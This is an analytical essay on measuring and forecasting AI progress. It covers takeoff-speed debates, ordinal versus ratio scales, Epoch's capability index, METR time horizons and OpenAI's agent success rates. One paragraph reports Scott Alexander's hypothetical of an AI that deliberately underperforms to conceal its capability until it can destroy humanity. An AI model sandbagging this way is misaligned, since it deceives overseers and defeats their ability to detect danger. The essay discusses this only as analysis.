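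Naam's second post avoids this mistake. It assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2, then follows later generations. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence and the amount of computing is fixed, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and never passes 4. Gwern objected to the assumption of fixed computing. If computing doubles with each generation, and the work done is proportional to computing times intelligence, the same rule gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Naam had noted that his model left out hardware improvements that come from elsewhere. The same law of difficulty can therefore produce a plateau or a steady doubling, depending on the supply of computing.

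Gwern also questioned whether the difficult problems in computer science textbooks are the ones an AI has to solve. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The work needed to guarantee a perfect answer can grow extremely fast as the list gets longer, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Protein folding was one of Naam's own examples of an exponentially hard problem, but AlphaFold 2 gets useful answers without solving the hardest cases exactly.

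Small advantages can also have large effects in competition. Gwern compared the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

These examples refute the claim that diminishing returns would keep AI too weak to matter, but they are weaker evidence that AI would improve quickly. A company that has to double its computing for every generation must find the money, chips and electricity. Naam was arguing mainly against the idea of an AI that becomes godlike "in the blink of an eye".

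### An argument from limits

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, collects the sceptical arguments. The writer compares AI to bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the edge of the dish, and expects AI to reach a limit soon. The essay lists five limits, any one of which is enough to stop exponential growth: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of scientific experiments and the unpredictability of the world.

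The essay's main argument is about data. Books and the internet hold much of what people know, and AI companies have already used a large share of them. Once that material runs out, an AI has to discover things for itself, which takes experiments. The writer accepts that programs can teach themselves Go or chess, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly, but argues that nobody can simulate the world without already understanding it. The writer concludes that AI will probably stop improving near the level of a very intelligent person who can remember all human knowledge.

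The best reply came from a commenter called Thomas, who agreed that growth would eventually level off but expected it to do so far above the human level. He argued that the relation between data and performance is specific to a particular kind of algorithm, and that better algorithms must be possible because people learn from much less data than language models do. Like Aaronson, he doubted that human brains were near the limit, noting that neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second, far slower than computer circuits.

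The writer answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, in which case people don't learn from so little. That weakens the comparison but isn't enough to defend the claim that there is a ceiling. The writer also conceded to another commenter that the limit on algorithms was the weakest of the five, but maintained that even a much better algorithm would have to wait for new knowledge.

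Developers have since partly overcome the shortage of text by using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The argument about data remains stronger where checking an answer requires a laboratory or a long wait. Even there, it is no reason to expect progress to stop at the level of one brilliant person. Even if it did, a world with a million copies of that person would be very different from the present one.

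### Smooth curves and sudden effects

Paul Christiano also expected AI to improve gradually, but his idea of gradual was much faster than Kelly's. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one, which will already be changing the world. He still put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

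Yudkowsky replied that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards, but it may not be one anybody cares about. Scott Alexander illustrated this on Astral Codex Ten with an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year.

| Years since the start | Effective IQ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 6 | 73 |
| 7 | 219 |

Alexander wrote that someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about the AI's progress on a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and that all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Its IQ triples in both years, and the second begins less than two and a half years after the first begins. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. The AI spends almost six years below that range, then crosses it in under seven months.

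An IQ of 0.1 has no real meaning, so the example doesn't show how fast actual systems improve. The suddenness also depends on the rate, since an AI that gained a steady ten points a year would need six years to cross the same range. But the example does show that progress can follow a smooth curve and still take us by surprise.

Gwern gave a real example in the comments. Language models had improved along a fairly steady trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, and GPT-3 roughly continued it. But no one could tell from the trend which score would make a model useful.

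Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were wrong. This was a fair demand, because a forecast of sudden change without a measure can't be tested until the change has happened. Yudkowsky distrusted economic measures because he expected regulators to keep useful systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market, so AI could become dangerous before it showed up in world output.

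Yudkowsky also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but nowhere near 10% of their impact, so a small design change can produce a large jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find any easy improvement early instead of leaving a large one to be discovered all at once. This is a good reason not to rely on the chimp comparison, though it assumes that developers can recognise easy improvements.

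Progress can also be gradual for a developer and sudden for everyone else. One reader of Astral Codex Ten was willing to believe that the playing strength of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, had risen continuously inside the company between 2014 and 2018. The public saw a previously unknown program suddenly beat a champion. Kelly's third step relied on the whole world watching, but outsiders can see only what companies show them.

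An AI might hide its progress as well. Alexander described one whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. It would reach 800 in a year, and its best strategy is to act less capable than it is until then. If it improved ten times more slowly, it would have to pretend for ten years. People would have more chances to catch it, but a chart of its apparent ability would look reassuring the whole time.

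## Whether intelligence has a unit that can double

Scott Alexander's imaginary AIs have IQs that double or triple on schedule, but real IQ scores can't double in any useful sense. Psychologists set the average score at 100 by convention. If they set it at 0 instead, everyone's score would drop by 100, and a person with an IQ of 130 would have one of 30. That person would go from 30% above average to infinitely far above it, although their intelligence hadn't changed. Nobody can calculate how fast intelligence doubles without a scale on which "twice as much" means something.

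### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. An interval scale also makes gaps comparable. The gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero. Six kilograms is twice three kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

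| Scale | Everyday example | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | "This model is better than that one" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | "AI is accelerating" |
| Ratio | Kilograms | "AI has doubled" |

A ranking can't show whether progress is accelerating, because that depends on how this year's gain compares with last year's. Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, each better than the one before. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would show steady progress, scores of 1, 2 and 10 would show acceleration, and scores of 1, 9 and 10 would show a slowdown. The models rank in the same order in all three cases.

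An interval scale can show whether gains keep doubling, which is one feature of exponential growth. If successive scores are 10, 11, 13 and 17, each gain is twice the previous one, wherever the zero is. But without a true zero, the scores don't show that the last system is 1.7 times as capable as the first.

### Chess ratings as a line and as an exponential

Ed Felten had to deal with this problem in January 2018, when readers objected that his straight line of chess ratings was really an exponential in disguise. Writing for Princeton CITP, he agreed that the mathematics allowed it. He described an alternative rating, ExpElo, that comes from exponentiating a player's Elo rating R. One version is

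S = 10^(R/400)

Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, while ExpElo predicts them from the ratio. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is

S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Two players rated 3,400 and 3,300 have S values of about 316 million and 178 million, a ratio of 1.78, so the stronger player should collect 1.78/2.78, or 64%, of the points. The ordinary Elo formula gives the same answer here and for every other pair of players.

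Felten's figure of 50 Elo points a year is linear growth in R. S doubles whenever R rises by 400 · log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, so the same record is also exponential growth in S, with a doubling time of 2.4 years. The doubling time also depends on the choice of scale. Dividing R by 200 instead of 400 in the exponent makes the new rating double every 1.2 years, and it still gives the same prediction for every game if one takes square roots before comparing players.

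The same trick works on anything that grows. Exponentiating a straight line produces an exponential, and taking the logarithm reverses this. Felten therefore thought the issue was which scale is the most natural measure of skill at the task. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it and Arpad Elo had proposed it long before anyone was arguing about AI. The U.S. Chess Federation also sorts players into classes such as expert and master, each 200 points wide.

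A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary, and so is that number's growth rate. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but answered that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels.

Error rates don't settle whether intelligence has a unit that can double, because a program that goes from 90% to 95% accuracy halves its errors but raises its accuracy by only about 6%. Liedes also conceded too little. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) credits Toby Ord with pointing out that the exponentiated rating is a true ratio scale of winning odds. On that scale, a player with a strength of zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent.

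Chess does have a quantity that can double, and on Felten's figures it doubled every 2.4 years. It is less clear whether that quantity is chess ability. Lewis notes that the best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The programs win so reliably partly because they find superhuman moves, but more because they never make the clear mistakes that lose games.

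### The ceiling in chess

Felten expected both versions of the rating to level off soon, because no player can do better than perfect play. He estimated the ceiling from error rates. Suppose a program picks a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves. It makes about one mistake every two games, so it plays roughly half its games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, it would split the points in those games and at worst lose the rest, so it would score at least about 25%. A player who scores 25% is about 200 Elo points weaker than the opponent, so the program is at most about 200 points below perfect play.

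Ken Regan, a computer scientist, estimated that perfect play would earn a chess rating of around 3,600. Stockfish, the best conventional program in Felten's data, was rated about 3,400, and Felten guessed that DeepMind's AlphaZero might be at 3,500. At 50 points a year, ratings could rise for only a few more years.

Ratings rose for longer than that. By 2025, Stockfish's rating on the CCRL, a widely used list for chess programs, was roughly 3,640, above the supposed limit. If the two figures are comparable, Stockfish gained about 34 points a year, so progress slowed but did not stop. Regan's estimate of the limit may have been too low, or ratings among programs that play mainly each other may have drifted upwards.

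The ceiling also appears in games between the strongest programs. Lewis describes how these programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers now start tournament games from positions that favour one side. This brings out differences between programs, but it also changes the skill the games test. A program can gain points by exploiting an advantage that its opponent would never have allowed in an ordinary game.

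### How Epoch AI builds its index

General-purpose models rarely play each other at anything, and many have never taken the same tests. To compare them, Epoch AI borrowed item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope a controls how fast scores rise as models improve. The table compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

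| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, but it is soon too easy for better ones.

A small example shows how overlapping results link models and benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's capability is 140. Model B scores 73%, so B's capability is 150. If B then scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark has a difficulty of 160. The formula predicts that A would score 12% on the harder benchmark, even though A was never tested on it.

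Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, along with the uncertainty in each, rather than working through the chain one link at a time. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force progress to follow a straight line over time.

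The formula doesn't determine a zero or a unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's current scale defines their scores as 130 and 150.

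GPT-5 scores 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and 15% above it on the current one. Neither percentage is meaningful because each depends on the choice of scale, so the ECI can't support a claim that AI has doubled. Epoch AI does treat the ECI as an interval scale, writing in its FAQ that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate.

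### The record since GPT-4

The table gives scores, with 90% intervals, for some of the models that had the highest score when they came out. The scores are mostly from data Epoch AI collected in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out too late for that dataset, so its score is from a separate Epoch AI estimate.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
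| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds results. GPT-4, for example, scored 125.8 in an earlier edition. The two fixed models have no interval because they define the scale.

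The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, compared with 14 a year since September 2024. The trend through June 2026 pointed to about 165 in early September, with a range of 162 to 171, so GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the trend but well within the normal scatter.

Progress was slower before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Another Epoch analysis, which tracks models without reasoning separately, puts their progress at only 6 points a year.

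A single measure isn't enough to establish that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues also found a break in their data in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran the same method on synthetic data with no acceleration, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

In a more demanding check in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics. Several curves that keep steepening did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts at each program and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have recently trained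 them for. It also had only about a year of earlier data, which is too little to rule out a change.

### Lewis's argument that every scale falls short

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI capability is even an interval scale. The ECI can't show that AI capability has doubled, and if he is right, it can't show that capability is accelerating either.

Lewis separates a test score from the skill it measures, and that skill from what people really care about. Even if these are only loosely related, their order can be preserved, so a model with a higher mathematics score is probably better at mathematics. Saying how much better requires a much closer relationship. Football scouts can measure exactly how fast a player runs, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional or kick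 the ball ten times as hard.

Ordinary benchmark scores fail this test because equal gains in score can differ greatly in value. An autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right may be useless, because its value depends on getting the last fraction of a per cent right. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be enormously valuable at a success rate of 1%, and further gains would matter less.

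Elo ratings suit games, where skill means beating opponents. A researcher could also treat each benchmark question as a game between the model and the test. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, twice those of a model that answers a third. But these ratings measure only the odds of answering those questions correctly. Lewis compares this to hiring. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always choose her, while a less careful employer will often choose Bob. Alice's odds of being hired depend on the employer, though her productivity is the same.

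A model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, has a real unit but is only indirectly connected to ability. Equal changes in a measure may not reflect equal changes in ability. For example, learning 1,000 more words improves a person's command of a language far more if they know 2,000 words than if they know 30,000.

Lewis objects that the ECI's equal steps come from its formula. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models. Because the slopes differ, a given gain in ECI points also doesn't change the odds by a fixed factor, unlike a gain in Elo points. A 15-point ECI gain multiplies the odds of success by 3.3 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by 23 on one with ARC-AGI's.

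His best evidence that equal steps in the index don't always feel equal is that an early version showed about twice as much improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users felt the reverse. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later improvement seem smaller, and that data on older models were too sparse to be reliable. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make it hard to say what result would count against the scale.

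In one comparison that Lewis cites, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark data as well as the S-curve did. He accepts that the broad trend would be much the same with either.

He worries more about which benchmarks people build. Once reasoning models arrived, researchers wrote many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the tests moved towards the models' strengths, the index could show an acceleration that a broader set of tasks would not. He suspects a similar effect in METR's chart, where models move from very short tasks to longer ones at about the point their progress speeds up.

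Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The difference in steepness between benchmarks might be real, and the formula might handle it correctly. In METR's case, William Fithian found an easy stretch, but it could not account for the faster growth after o1. Part of the acceleration may still be an artefact, but a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain all of it.

Lewis also concedes that some scales are better than others. Capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. People can also compare some gaps without any scale. Nearly everyone would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. With judgements like that, people could recognise a very large speed-up in AI, but they could not distinguish a gain of 14 points a year from one of 16.

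### The same progress on two charts

The ECI rises in a straight line while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, yet both describe much the same progress. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that connects them. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. As a formula, that is

H = H₀ · 2^((C − C₀)/5)

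where C₀ and H₀ are the score and horizon of a reference model. A gain of 15 points a year makes three doublings, or one every four months. This table follows an invented model line that starts with a score of 150 and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

| | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 30 minutes |
| After 1 year | 165 | 4 hours |
| After 2 years | 180 | 32 hours |
| After 3 years | 195 | 256 hours |

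Each year, the value in the index column rises by 15 and the value in the horizon column is multiplied by eight. An analyst would call progress steady from the index column alone and explosive from the horizon column alone.

Ho and colleagues found a similar relation for the 50% horizon. Using their original scale for C, they estimated the horizon in minutes as

H = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted the line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-4, with C = 1.60, the formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's 3.5. The horizon doubles with each increase of 0.19 in C, or about 4.5 points on today's scale.

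At 14 to 16 points a year, the five-point rule gives a doubling time of 4.3 to 3.8 months, near METR's estimate of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023. This agreement shows that the two measures have moved together, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's result, because the rule itself comes from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons. The rule could also break down for models beyond the range tested.

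The two charts look different because METR converts the logarithm of a model's time horizon back into hours, while Epoch AI has no comparable conversion to make for its ECI scores. That logarithm plays the same part as an ECI score, since METR's success curve depends on the logarithm of task length just as Epoch AI's depends on the difference between capability and difficulty. Lewis found that even the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes gives a nearly straight line, on which each extra six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

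The choice of chart doesn't affect a forecast if the forecaster applies the conversion consistently. Suppose the best 80% horizon is four hours and someone wants to know when it will reach 40 hours, a full working week. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. On the ECI, the same increase is 16.6 points, which also takes about 13 months at 15 points a year.

Even if Lewis's argument is right, people can predict when AI will reach a particular mark without knowing whether it has become twice as capable on the way. Lewis replies that the value of the forecast then depends on why that mark matters. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is worth predicting only if reaching it has consequences, such as a change in who does the work.

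### Whether human working time is a natural unit

Unlike the ECI, hours of human work have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. Companies pay for labour by the hour, so the unit already means something outside AI research. The link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI models is also an empirical finding, since models might have failed on short tasks as often as on long ones.

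However, the number of hours depends on who does the work. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers completed tasks from its code about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it hired. A model with a two-hour horizon based on the outsiders' times would have a 12-minute horizon based on the engineers' times. Like errors in the recorded times, this difference affects the doubling time only if the ratio between the two groups' times changes with task length.

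Lewis's deeper objection is that the time people need may itself rise exponentially with difficulty. He sketches the relation as

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Someone who knows the multiplication table can answer a question from it in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, an AI whose ability rose in equal steps would have an exponentially growing horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The doubling would then reflect how human completion times rise with difficulty, rather than exponential improvement in the AI. Research on how long people take to complete tests gives this some support, since their times tend to spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale.

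Lewis also thinks it absurd to treat hours as a direct measure of capability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If hours measured capability directly, the 426 minutes gained from one upgrade a few months later would exceed all the progress AI had made from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Every exponential has this property, including Moore's law. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the new chip adds as many as the old one had. Nobody finds that absurd, because the figure only counts transistors. The result sounds wrong for AI only if the hours a task takes are supposed to measure intelligence. It may still be correct as a statement about the length of task a model can finish.

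Working time is therefore a natural unit for tasks and a convenient one for ability, but it cannot measure tasks that humans cannot do. Lewis wonders how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If such a physicist would never have discovered it, the task has no length in human hours, and an AI that could do it would have no place on METR's scale.

Lewis regards money as the least bad alternative. The amount customers pay for a better model is on a ratio scale, and a doubling of unemployment would matter whatever anyone thought about intelligence. But prices also depend on competition, subsidies and how quickly firms learn to use new tools, so revenue can double in a year when the models have barely improved.

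## Whether benchmark growth carries over to real work

METR's time horizon doubles every few months on tasks that come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. Most paid work has neither, so a forecast of when AI will do someone's job depends on how well the trend carries over to such work. If AI can handle only shorter tasks at work, but their length grows just as fast, the forecast is early by a fixed amount. If their length also grows more slowly, the forecast's error increases every year.

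### Objections to METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. His evidence on realism comes from METR's own 2025 study, which listed how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, and none involves working with or competing against other AI agents. Few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake. The task environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

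METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate every task that takes people at least a minute. On the messier half, no model in the study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as the study's main result. But a success rate can be low and still rise quickly, and METR found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half. That answers only part of his objection, because a program could grade even the messier tasks.

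METR (2026) conceded much of the rest in a January note on the limits of time horizons. Developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning, and they train models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard. Many of METR's tasks also require no prior knowledge of a codebase (a product's source code), while employees rely on that knowledge every day. Timothy B. Lee made a similar point in Understanding AI. METR and its critics therefore agree that time horizons probably overstate what AI can do at work, but disagree mainly about whether the trend is still informative.

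Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the original suite, has public solutions for about a third of its tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would raise a model's score, but they would produce a rising trend only if newer models had memorised more of them, or answers to longer tasks. That is possible, since developers keep adding training data.

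Witkin is most critical of how METR measured human working times. The 97 HCAST tasks had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each, mostly by engineers from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which he thinks gave them a reason to work slowly.

The bonuses weaken this objection. An engineer who completed a task earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on it. The fastest also earned the full hourly rate times the same average. At $100 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus for being fastest is $400. An extra hour of work earns $100, so dawdling for an hour pays only if it reduces the chance of winning that bonus by less than 25 percentage points. METR acknowledges that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but it considers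 consistency more important, which is correct for measuring the doubling time.

The small number of long tasks also made the original chart easy to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the two-to-four-hour range had only about six tasks, all of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. Most came from cybersecurity contests, in which players attack a prepared computer system to find hidden text. A developer could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training it for such contests, though this is not evidence that any developer did so.

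### OpenAI's agents at work

AI companies can avoid many of these problems by recording what happens when their own staff use AI. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents, AI systems that write and run software to carry out a request. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

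Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
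| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

The two lowest figures are for building software, the field that METR's suite covers best. The agents' difficulties at OpenAI therefore can't be just a result of AI being good at programming and bad at everything else. Unlike the code in most benchmark tasks, production code has to work with large existing systems.

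The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company judged success. An AI classifier, which sorts cases into categories, examined the tasks researchers had given to agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. It also left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people doing the tasks. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably tidier than the rest, so even this sample may overstate how well the agents perform.

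The two editions counted successes differently, so their figures don't form a single series. The September edition, which covered January to July, counted some tasks as successes even though a researcher had helped, including more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the November figures cover only work completed without human intervention, and Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its method. If both editions otherwise judged success alike, and the September proportion held in March, counting tasks completed with help would raise that month's success rate from 13% to more than 26%.

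OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. Suppose a researcher gives agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks, which succeed 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, which succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If the researcher switches to four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the overall rate rises to 68% even though the agents haven't improved. The September edition reported marked growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work agents do best. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate.

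OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also asked, in two separate questions, how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and the researchers work for a company that sells such agents. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are quick to spot, but TechRadar reports that many are not, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

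### Hours at 50%, minutes at 80%

Naam estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the company's data, and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Under the five-point rule for converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's 80% horizons, the companies' models should have had horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overestimated the horizons by a factor of more than 100.

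A horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with nearly 50% success on tasks of two to four hours because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, and OpenAI's two October figures are enough to draw one. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is twice as long, at 5.7 hours.

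Success rates of 46% and 35% mean odds of 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Doubling the task length therefore divides the odds by 1.58. Even odds lie about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, at 2 hours 13 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Reaching it from even odds takes

ln 4 / ln 1.58 ≈ 3.0

halvings of the task length, which gives about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the other column.

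| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. A one-percentage-point change in October's success rate on the longer tasks would move October's 80% horizon to 13 or 20 minutes. The same change in March's rate would move March's horizon to 9 or 17 minutes, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the 80% horizon grew at all. The 50% horizon clearly grew, doubling about every four to six months. That is not far from METR's pace, though the March calculation relies on extending the curve to tasks shorter than two hours.

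Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, agents became able to finish longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would support Marcus's objection that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't show how reliable agents are. In METR's suite, however, the 50% and 80% horizons double at about the same rate.

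### How large the gap is

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures may be caused by something other than the model. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and their tools can break. This matters a great deal at an 80% success rate, because if a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any task length.

The unadjusted October figures show how much such failures could matter. If 10% of the tasks in each group were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes. The benchmark figure of nine hours would then be 20 times as long as the first horizon and 12 times as long as the second. Naam's claim of a large gap is therefore well supported, but the claim that it is a factor of 33 is less so.

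Much of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is measured. Naam acknowledges that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the professionals METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, the comparison mixes specialists' hours with those of slower professionals. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. Ten is the top of the expected range, so the right correction may be smaller.

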